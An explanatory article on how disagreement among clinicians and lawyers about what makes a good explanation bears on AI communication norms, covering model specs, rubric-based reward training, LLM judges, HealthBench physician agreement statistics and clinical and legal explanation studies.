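# How expert disagreement about good explanations should shape AI communication norms

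## What are AI communication norms, and what does it mean to disagree about an explanation?

A communication norm is a standard for how an AI model should present and explain what it tells people. One norm might be "state the main uncertainty", while others concern length, technical vocabulary, or whether the reasons should come before the conclusion. The companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, collect their norms in a specification, or spec, which is a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes that company's spec as a target for training and evaluation, meant mainly for human readers.

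Writing AI communication norms for medicine or law takes knowledge that a developer's staff may lack, so developers often ask clinicians, lawyers and other experts what a good explanation contains. The experts give different answers, and how much this matters depends on what they disagree about. Researchers use the word "disagreement" for several things, which they measure in different ways.

Suppose a woman comes home from a ten-hour flight with one calf swollen and sore, and asks an AI model what to do. The model recommends an ultrasound scan the same day. It adds that swelling in one leg after a long flight can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, that a clot can travel to the lungs, and that the cause may instead be a strained muscle. Everything after the recommendation is the explanation, which is the text a model gives a reader to account for an answer or recommendation.

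An engineer might want a different explanation, which traces the internal components of the network that led to the word "ultrasound". Researchers call that work mechanistic interpretability. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025; XAI is explainable AI) uses "explanation" for both this technical analysis and the text that reaches a reader. For communication norms, it works better to limit the word to the text, because the two serve different people. A developer looking for a bug may want to see the circuits, but the woman with the swollen calf wants to know whether she has to go out again tonight.

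Another reason to distinguish them is that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, with no access to information about how that process went (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). The sentence about clots therefore may or may not describe what happened inside the model.

### From a spec to a training signal

The guideline closest to "state the main uncertainty" in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is to "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision of the spec in August 2026. A written guideline cannot train a model by itself. OpenAI calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the exact training recipe, so the best guide to the steps between guideline and trained model is published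 research on training with rubrics, though OpenAI's own methods may differ.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats general principles and rubrics as the same thing at two levels of detail, where the principles apply to every question and the rubric states what they mean for a particular one. In the swollen calf example, the norm might become "tells the reader that the cause may be harmless and that a scan is needed to find out".

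Someone had to decide that this is the main uncertainty, and a vascular specialist might have picked another, such as whether to start a blood thinner before the scan result comes back. So an expert's judgement shapes the norm before any grading begins.

It enters again with the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. In one variant they gave an "essential" item a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. A grader, in their case another language model (an LLM judge), marked each item as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met:

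$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the rubric for the calf example has four criteria: recommend a scan today (1.0), explain why a clot is dangerous (0.7), state the main uncertainty (0.7), and use plain words (0.3). A response that meets all four scores 1. One that omits only the uncertainty scores 2.0/2.7, or about 0.74. If the expert had labelled the uncertainty "optional" (0.3), the same omission would have lowered the score by 0.13 instead of 0.26.

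For each question, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the model, had the judge score them, and adjusted the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Repeated over thousands of questions, this teaches the model whatever the criteria reward, which may not match the spec. For instance, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, so a rubric that rewarded every hedge would train the model against that ranking.

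Experts can influence AI communication norms without writing any criteria, because whoever supplies the reference answers used to write the criteria supplies part of the norm. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write the rubrics used in training, working from reference answers that stood in for expert guidance. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Models trained on rubrics derived from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

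An expert's intention is easiest to lose at the grading step. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters and finds that the judges erred in the same direction wherever a score level depended on something the criterion didn't state. For example, people marking language learners' essays may compare them with other learners' essays, a convention the rubric doesn't mention. Literal reading is only one possible cause, and the paper's data can't distinguish it from habits the judges share from training. Still, a clinician who writes "states the main uncertainty" probably has a standard in mind for what counts, and an LLM judge is given only those four words. Developers can involve experts again at this step by checking the judge's marks against the experts' own.

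Some criteria also seem easier to train than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a small training run with expert-curated criteria produced the largest gains on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unresolved. If that holds more widely, a model may learn to sound suitably unsure before it learns to identify the uncertainty that matters.

### Plausible, faithful and expert-aligned explanations

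An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2026), a benchmark for explanations in specialist fields, adds a third property called expert alignment, which is whether the explanation relies on the criteria that an expert in the field would use.

Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician estimating the risk would look at factors such as advanced age and a raised temperature. A model might predict correctly from the patient's demeanour alone and report this truthfully. Its explanation would be faithful and could sound sensible to a layperson, but it would have low expert alignment.

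In the swollen calf example, the explanation could also fail in the opposite way, by being plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the model recommends scans to frightened people, and it recommended this one because the woman wrote that she was frightened. Its paragraph about flights and clots would convince her and match a specialist's reasoning fairly well, but it would be unfaithful because it omits the model's actual reason. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned early that the demand for user-friendly explanations may push models in this direction.

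A clinician who reads only the text cannot catch this, so expert approval of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the input and checking how the answer changes. For example, they might delete the flight from the woman's question and see whether the model still recommends the scan. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that even these tests work for LLMs, since removing a comma can change a model's answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers each time it is run.

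Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a layperson who is persuaded by technical vocabulary and a doctor who sees the flawed reasoning beneath it. They also argue that an ambiguous case can have several valid explanations, and that scoring a model against only one therefore makes one person's view the standard. Expert alignment has the same weakness, though less obviously. Asking how "an expert" would reason assumes that experts in the field reason alike, and Havaldar and colleagues had their experts agree on a list of criteria before scoring began.

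### Content, application and ranking disagreement

Give the calf explanation to an emergency physician and a family doctor.

Experts may disagree about what an explanation should contain, which is content disagreement. The emergency physician wants the explanation to list the signs that call for an ambulance, such as sudden breathlessness or chest pain, and would leave out the possibility of a strained muscle because it gives the patient an excuse to stay at home. The family doctor would mention that possibility, since a patient who has heard only about clots will spend the evening terrified. The two would write different rubrics before grading any response.

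In application disagreement, both doctors accept a criterion but differ about whether an explanation meets it. Both now agree that the explanation must state the main uncertainty. The family doctor reads "may still turn out to be a strained muscle" and marks the criterion as met. The emergency physician marks it as not met because the sentence doesn't indicate how likely a clot is. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) study application disagreement in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians marked the same criterion on the same response, and they split in 22.5% of cases.

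Ranking disagreement is about which of two explanations is better. One version might state the uncertainty but omit the warning signs, while another gives the warning signs but omits the uncertainty. Even if the two doctors agree on every mark for both versions, the family doctor will prefer the first and the emergency physician the second.

A study of one of these kinds of disagreement does not measure the others, though it is easily misread that way. Most rubric studies give every rater the same criteria, which removes content disagreement before anything is measured. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) shows how large the effect can be, at least for LLM evaluators. Agreement was close to random when each evaluator built its own rubric. Giving them all the same dimensions to score produced the largest rise, and across the paper's variants the average correlation rose from about 0.24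 to about 0.62. Human experts may behave differently, but high agreement on a shared rubric does not show whether the raters would have chosen that rubric themselves.

People who agree on the marks can still rank answers differently if they weight the criteria differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One answer names two options and mentions the cost; the other is short and picks a single option. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 on the four criteria, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the larger and smaller weights makes the second win by the same margin, even though the marks haven't changed.

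If nobody specifies how much each criterion counts, the grader may supply its own weights. Pan and colleagues gave an LLM judge, GPT-6.1-sol, pairs of answers in which each answer was better on some criteria, with no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. The judge picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had relied on.

People can also disagree about individual criteria but agree on an overall judgment. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scoring students' written answers disagreed on most of the criteria for economics but agreed more on the overall score.

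When two experts prefer different explanations, the preference alone doesn't reveal why. Pan and colleagues used ratings in which four people had each judged pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also picked an overall favourite. They looked at cases where one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so weighting the criteria differently could not change which response came out ahead. A rater's own marks pointed to a response other than their favourite in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Using the other three raters' average marks instead, the figure was 28.8%. In these cases the raters' favourites followed from how they had applied the criteria, whereas the preferences in the example of the two doctors followed from how they weighted them.

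The way a study collects ratings also affects its results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score responses from 1 to 7, sometimes singly and sometimes two at a time, and the resulting orderings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Raters tend to agree more when they compare pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators who scored items singly used the scale very differently: one gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Their rankings agreed more when they chose between two items. Comparative judgement uses this idea to build a scale from many such choices, but it would not show that the two doctors want different things in an explanation.

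### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and it flatters raters who approve nearly everything. Suppose the two doctors each approve or reject 100 explanations:

| | Family doctor approves | Family doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician approves | 70 | 10 |
| Emergency physician rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. But each doctor approves 80% of the explanations. If they handed out those approvals at random, both would approve $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ of the time and both would reject $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ of the time, which makes chance agreement $p_e$ 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the part of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the raters actually cover:

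$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Agreement is about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which sounds much worse than an agreement rate of 80%.

Kappa also depends on how often the raters approve. If the doctors had agreed on approving 40 and rejecting 40, and again split on 20 (ten each way), observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. Anyone comparing kappas across studies needs the approval rates too.

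Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Borgohain and Mariathas report a kappa of about 0.43, close to the one in the worked example, for three language models that sorted rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative. Observed agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement was 0.65.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from one source. For example, Borgohain and Mariathas trace 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks to which physician gave them.

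## How much do clinicians disagree about explanations?

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 and on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their models. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

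Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones penalise content that a response should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses the rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applies describe content to avoid. The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

HealthBench's criteria apply to the whole response, including the medical advice, so they don't measure explanations separately. But some, such as those on hedging and asking for missing details, are close to communication norms.

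OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4.1 marks responses as a physician would. For 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important, it collected physicians' marks, usually two for each response. It compared the marks using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that checks the "met" and "not met" marks separately and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by marking everything "met". Physicians agreed with each other only modestly, scoring between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians, so it matches a physician about as well as another physician does.

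OpenAI's paper lists possible reasons for the physicians' disagreement, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style. It doesn't measure how much each contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the marks to find out.

### How often physicians split, and over what

The 22.5% split rate comes from 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response.

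Overall they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who marked at random, but each said "met" that often, would split on about 35% of cases. A split rate of 22.5% therefore puts kappa at roughly 0.36, close to the figure for the two doctors in the worked example. (This is only approximate, because it pools 34 criteria that physicians approve at different rates.)

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed somewhat more about some topics than others. They disagreed most often about whether a response asked for the context it needed (30.0%), less often about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least often about hedging (19.2%). The relative agreement about hedging is mildly encouraging for a norm like "state the main uncertainty".

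Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the marks by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician marked the case | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician was marking | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The value in the first row is very small, which means physicians differ little in how strict or lenient they are overall. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer can't fix this kind of disagreement by dropping the harshest graders.

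The second row is larger because responses meet some criteria more often than others, which doesn't make those criteria more or less contentious. The criterion being judged accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the statistical model.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has terms only for the physician and the criterion, so the remainder also includes differences between responses that physicians agree about. For example, if both physicians judge that one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference is counted in the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the figure with noise in physicians' judgement, which comes close to treating it all as disagreement.

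The split rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from differences between cases. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance between two physicians marking the same case is half the probability that they split, which is 0.225/2, or about 0.11. The total variance in the marks is about 0.18. After subtracting the small part due to physicians' general strictness, we find that about 60% of the total variance comes from physicians reacting differently to the same case, and a little over 20% comes from differences between cases that both physicians recognise. Most of the variation is therefore still disagreement about particular cases, but the share is well below 81.8%.

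Borgohain and Mariathas found nothing that predicted these disagreements well. They compared 26 medical specialties, and none of the 300 pairs differed reliably. Physicians marking within their own specialty split about as often as those marking outside it, although this is weak evidence because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked. Physicians split slightly more often on criteria with more evaluative wording, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. A model using simple features, such as the length of the response, scored 0.58 at identifying contested cases, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A model using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

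Physicians agreed more about clearly good and bad responses than about borderline ones. Part of this is arithmetic, because when nearly all physicians pass a response, few are left to disagree. After a correction for this, response quality explained about 3% of the variation.

### Missing information divides physicians more than medical uncertainty does

Physicians separately labelled 711 of the HealthBench prompts, by consensus, according to the kind of uncertainty they contained.

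Reducible uncertainty is the kind that more information or a clearer question would remove. For example, the woman with the swollen calf might not have said whether she is pregnant or has had a clot before. Irreducible uncertainty remains even when everyone has the facts, as when doctors don't fully agree on whether a small clot below the knee needs blood thinners or only a repeat scan.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
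|---|---|---|
| Any reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Irreducible uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds that clinicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, although the interval (0.82 to 1.25) is compatible with a small effect in either direction.

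This is surprising, because one might expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is unsettled. Physicians may find it easy to agree that a response should admit an open question, and they can see whether it does. But when facts about the patient are missing, each physician has to fill them in. One physician might picture a healthy thirty-year-old and find the calf explanation adequate, while another pictures a pregnant woman and finds it negligent. The data can't confirm this, since nobody asked the physicians what they had assumed.

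The result may apply only to the hedging criteria. Weighted by the number of cases, the three rates average 19.2%, exactly the rate for the hedging criteria, so the labelled cases are probably just the hedging ones. Missing information might matter more or less for other criteria. The comparison also doesn't hold the criteria constant, so some of the gap could arise because prompts with missing information came with criteria that are harder to mark. In a second set of labels, covering 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more often when the prompt gave too little context (35.3% of cases) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

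Physicians split about twice as often when a case is missing information, but the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether they split. Most cases with missing information (72%) produced no split, and a fair number of cases without any uncertainty did, so the label does little to predict whether physicians will split on a particular case. If filling in the missing facts lowered the rate of disagreement in cases with missing information to that of the other cases, the rate would halve to about 13%.

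The number of graders is a more basic limit. 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so almost every disagreement is one physician against another. A split could mean that the profession is evenly divided, or that one of the two holds a view that hardly any colleague shares. No physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from marks that the same physician would change on another day, a distinction that matters a lot in the theory of noise.

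### Agreement depends on the task

All of this is application disagreement. In similar studies, the level of agreement varies with what the clinicians judge.

In *MedHELM*, a collection of tests for medical language models (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), clinicians scored 56 model outputs: 31 notes summarising a consultation and 25 answers to health questions. The intraclass correlation between clinicians was 0.43, with a confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.59. A higher value means more agreement, because the coefficient reflects how much of the variation in scores comes from the outputs. (The 2.4% in HealthBench is the share that comes from the physicians, so a lower value there means more agreement.) Bedi and colleagues had already adjusted the scores for each clinician's general leniency, and the correlation would probably have been lower without that adjustment.

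The paper also reports that a jury of three language models agreed with the clinicians slightly better (0.47) than the clinicians agreed with each other. But the jury's interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so 56 outputs are too few to show that the jury is better.

Clinicians agree more when the question is purely factual. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), physicians judged whether a fact was present in a clinical summary, and a single physician reached a kappa of 0.67 against the majority vote of seven. Matching a majority is easier than matching another individual, so comparing this result with HealthBench somewhat overstates the difference in agreement. But deciding whether a fact is present also seems easier than deciding whether a response hedged enough.

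Specific criteria may help for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues had separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians mark the same 82,500 criterion-response pairs. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the responses. For HealthBench's physicians, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Many of the Chinese criteria specify a drug, dose or laboratory threshold, which leaves less to interpret, but the two projects differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

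The responses the Chinese physicians disagreed about were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed. The two doctors disagreed about "may still turn out to be a strained muscle" because it also left something implicit.

### What a shared rubric leaves out

Physicians who mark HealthBench responses can only mark each criterion as met or not met, so they cannot object to the criteria themselves. Bedi and colleagues argue that the benchmark's rubrics favour exhaustive, risk-averse responses, but a physician who thinks that a frightened patient needs three sentences has no way to record that view. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, argues that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without explaining why one element should count more than another. It proposes generating criteria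 from medical guidelines instead. That would make the reasons easier to trace, although guidelines cover treatment much more fully than how to explain it to a patient.

One result in *ClinConsensus* suggests how much disagreement about content might be hidden here. Physicians from major Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 cases, and an independent group graded them against criteria that other physicians had written for the benchmark. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30 per case. The middle half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

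The physicians did not necessarily reject the other two-thirds. With thirty criteria, someone writing an answer may leave out a point they would happily accept if a colleague suggested it. Most of those who wrote and scored the answers were also residents, who are still in training. So reading 34% as a measure of what physicians think belongs in an answer greatly overstates their disagreement. The figure does show that a physician's own idea of a sufficient answer can be much shorter than the list other physicians produce when asked for criteria.

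### What clinicians ask for

Researchers can directly measure disagreement about what explanations should contain only if they let clinicians choose the content. Several small studies do this, but nearly all of them concern explanations of a prediction for the clinician's own use. A doctor may want one explanation of a risk score for themselves and think a patient should read a different one.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 78% were nurses and only 9% were physicians. The participants saw predictions of whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, which a model had made from the admission note. Four kinds of explanation came with the predictions:

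- highlighted words that pushed the prediction up or down, found by altering the note and watching the prediction change (a method called LIME)
- highlighted words that the model's internal attention weights had emphasised
- the records of three similar patients
- a short written list of reasons for and against the prediction

Fifteen clinicians put the written reasons first, twelve put LIME first, and at most five put the similar patients first. Nobody chose the attention highlights, which often fell on words like "of" and "with". Two clinicians picked at random from this group would share a first choice about 36% of the time.

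Time pressure explains some of the split. One participant said that highlights save time, but that written reasons would be better if clinicians had more time. If that view is typical, clinicians disagree partly because they had different situations in mind, and the same person might choose differently when less busy.

The clinicians' approval of the written reasons also doesn't show that the reasons were faithful, because GPT-4 wrote them and a different model made the prediction.

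*Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026), a study from Bangladesh, found more agreement. Fourteen clinicians each reviewed three pregnancies, one with a low predicted risk, one medium and one high. For each pregnancy, they chose between a bare risk score, a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction, and a hybrid that added simple clinical rules and the patient's measurements to the chart. They chose the hybrid 30 out of 42 times (71%).

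| Preferred explanation | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Chart only | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk score only | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that when the predicted risk was high, the group split only eight to six in favor of the hybrid. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this, though with so few people it is hard to know whether the change reflects the risk or chance. All 42 choices came from the same 14 people, who had less than five years of experience and mostly came from teaching hospitals. The hybrid also contained everything in the chart plus more, so choosing it may show only that junior clinicians like extra information when it has no downside for them. Still, the result is evidence that clinicians with similar backgrounds can converge on a format.

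### How much information is enough?

Clinicians who agree on a diagnosis can still disagree about explanations. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight German physicians ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness. The physicians had to diagnose each as an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. All eight chose the correct diagnosis in eight cases. In the other two, everyone who gave an answer chose the same diagnosis.

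The physicians were no longer unanimous when Liedeker and colleagues interviewed them about explanations. Some wanted to add things like graphics or statistics about similar patients, while others worried that more information would overload them or discourage them from using the tool. They also disliked getting the same type of argument for every case, and suggested more detail for complicated cases and for less experienced doctors.

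The same division shows up in Australian intensive care. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They counted how many of the 14 raised each wish:

| What the clinicians wanted | Raised by |
|---|---|
| Useful data such as trends in vital signs | 10 |
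| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Simple, optional and concise explanations | 7 |
| The level of certainty and possible bias | 6 |
| Clear graphics with minimal text | 5 |
| In-depth analysis of why the patient may deteriorate | 3 |

The four who didn't mention trends may want them too, and someone can ask for a short explanation with a detailed one a click away. But an explanation that covers the patient's history, the trends, the certainty and the likely causes will not be concise. One senior nurse wondered whether clinicians wanted an explanation at all.

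Twelve of the 14 said they trust a tool more when it matches their own way of thinking about the patient. Rahman and colleagues treat this as agreement, which in a sense it is, but if clinicians think about a patient differently, an explanation that matches one clinician's thinking will not match another's. Everyone could approve a norm such as "follow the clinician's reasoning" without settling what the explanation should contain.

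The Australian clinicians were more relaxed about a different kind of inconsistency. When interviewers showed them two methods that gave different reasons for the same warning, they mostly didn't mind as long as the warning was correct, because they planned to examine the patient anyway. A patient at home with a swollen calf can't do a clinical examination, so this tolerance may not carry over to explanations for the public.

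### Clinicians may not know what they want until they see it

Developers usually learn what experts want by asking them, but there are signs that the answers are unreliable. Liedeker and colleagues had the eight physicians write their own explanations before showing them any. Ruling out alternative diagnoses was one of the most common patterns. Yet the physicians gave low ratings to machine-written explanations that took the same approach, and said they would rarely use similar ones with a colleague.

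The physicians may have disliked the execution. The machine versions followed a fixed template with two features per argument, while a doctor might write that a seizure was typical and that nothing suggested another diagnosis. The physicians also said they had no information about the system's reliability. Whatever the reason, a developer who had copied the pattern from the doctors' own writing would have expected the physicians to like the explanations more.

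Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a tool to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. So the team showed them predictions without explanations, each time after the clinicians had decided on the infant's care, to see what they would ask.

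The clinicians had no questions about the first infant, because they and the tool agreed. They were slightly worried about the second, but the tool estimated the risk at 1%. One clinician asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. The developers had expected questions about how the model worked, but she wanted to know whether it was looking at the same things she was.

The developers found a way to provide this by watching the clinicians disagree. One of three clinicians saw signs of cerebral palsy in an infant and the other two didn't. She replayed a ten-second stretch of the video three times, pointing at the screen, until the others saw it too. Nobody described the sign in words. The team then graphed the predicted risk for each five-second window so that clinicians could find and rewatch the stretch that had raised the risk.

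The hardest test was the eighth infant, for whom the tool estimated a 76% risk while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician looked at the graph, wondered what she had missed, rewatched the video and further assessed the infant's movements. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The study covers only nine infants and three clinicians who worked together, so it can't show whether clinicians in general would want the same thing. It does suggest that a developer who asks experts to write down their criteria will miss some of what those experts care about. These clinicians wanted evidence they could check themselves, but they realised this only when a prediction didn't match their own judgement.

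## How much do judges and lawyers disagree about explanations?

Unlike doctors, judges usually have to explain their decisions. In Europe this duty comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights reads that guarantee as including a right to a reasoned judgment, although the Article doesn't mention reasons. Lawyers therefore began arguing about the purpose of explanations long before AI developers did.

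The reasons in a judgment justify the decision to the parties, above all to the one who lost. They also help the losing side decide whether to appeal, allow a higher court to check the decision, and show other people how courts will treat similar cases.

These uses call for different content. Suppose a landlord kept a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop. The tenant sued, showed the judge a photo of the burn that she said she took on the day she moved in, and lost. To justify the decision to her, the judge has to explain in words she can follow why the photo wasn't convincing. An appeal court needs the findings of fact separated from the legal rule, because it will usually accept the facts and check the law. Someone moving into a flat next week wants to know who has to prove what the worktop looked like at the start, and whether an undated photo counts. A judge can write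 for all of these readers, but the judgment gets longer, and a lawyer may skip the paragraph that matters most to the tenant.

Two judges can both meet the legal minimum and still write very different explanations. Judges must answer the arguments that could change the outcome, but not every argument, and the European Court allows for national differences in how judges draft judgments. If a convicted person sat through the whole trial, the Court may even presume that they know the reasons when the judgment barely states them. The European duty is also formal, in that it requires reasons without testing whether they are correct, while Brazil and Mexico require more.

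### Judicial traditions and judges' preferences

For most of its history, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, wrote each judgment as a single long sentence that led from the rule to the result through a chain of "whereas" clauses. It didn't discuss competing arguments, and its judges published no dissents. The court switched to ordinary sentences and numbered paragraphs in 2019 and now gives fuller reasons in important cases, but its judgments are still short by English or American standards. A common-law opinion can run to dozens of pages, in which a named judge discusses earlier cases, answers the losing side, and sometimes replies to a dissenting colleague.

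Part of the difference comes from how judgments are used. In common-law systems, a higher court's reasoning binds later courts, so a judgment needs to include enough of it for lawyers to work out what the case decided. French judgments don't bind later courts in this way, and much of the argument appears in separate documents by the reporting judge and the advocate general. A French judge and an English judge might therefore agree about which arguments matter and differ only about where to write them down. If so, comparing their judgments would overstate how much they disagree.

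In 2008 the Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of serving judges, recommended that judgments be clear, consistent, and written in simple language that anyone can understand. This joint recommendation can't show how much judges differ, since nobody argues for unclear judgments. In surveys in the United States, judges have tended to prefer that lawyers' briefs be short and in plain English. But a brief argues for one side and addresses an expert reader, so these preferences are a poor guide to what a judge would want an AI model to tell a tenant.

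Sitting judges do not appear to have rated explanations written by AI models in any study. The measurements below come from practising lawyers and legal scholars, and the only data from sitting judges are their votes and written judgments.

Legal theorists also differ about what an AI explanation should do in court. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask why litigants should be able to contest the output of AI tools that assist judges. On a utilitarian view, the point is to catch errors. On other views, contesting the output has value even if it doesn't change the result, because it respects the litigant as a rational agent or as a person in a relationship with others.

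The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role, but Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that legislation leaves important choices open. One is whether to explain the system in general or the specific output. ADELE, a pilot tool that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, offers only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by legal merit, has a language model write specific reasons for each classification. The specific reasons look more useful to a litigant, but they may be plausible without reflecting how the system actually reached its classification. Another open choice is whether a plausible approximation is good enough. A theorist who cares about catching errors has reason to object to a misleading approximation. One who cares about respect might object for a different reason,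 or might care more that someone addressed the litigant's own case at all.

### Two lawyers reading the same facts

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) measured how much two human-rights lawyers agreed about which facts support a decision. One had been a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights. The other was a visiting law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. Both were co-authors, and neither was a judge.

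The lawyers read the facts sections of 40 of the Court's judgments, which averaged 2,764 words. They knew which articles of the Convention each applicant accused the state of violating. Many applicants relied on more than one article, so there were 76 pairs of case and article. For each pair, the lawyers predicted whether the Court had found a violation and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction. They had already practised on ten other cases and helped to refine the guidelines.

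The resulting dataset, RAVE, comes closer to measuring content disagreement than anything in HealthBench, because each lawyer chose the supporting facts without a list of criteria to follow. Xu and colleagues compared the highlights word by word and found a mean kappa of 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56:

| Kappa | Case-and-article pairs |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 38 |
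| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13 |

One lawyer highlighted 485 words per pair on average and the other 373. By a rough calculation, a kappa of 0.24 means they would have about 150 highlighted words in common in a facts section of average length, compared with about 65 if they had highlighted at random. Each lawyer would have left out more than half of what the other chose. They would still agree on about 80% of all the words, because both left most of the text unhighlighted.

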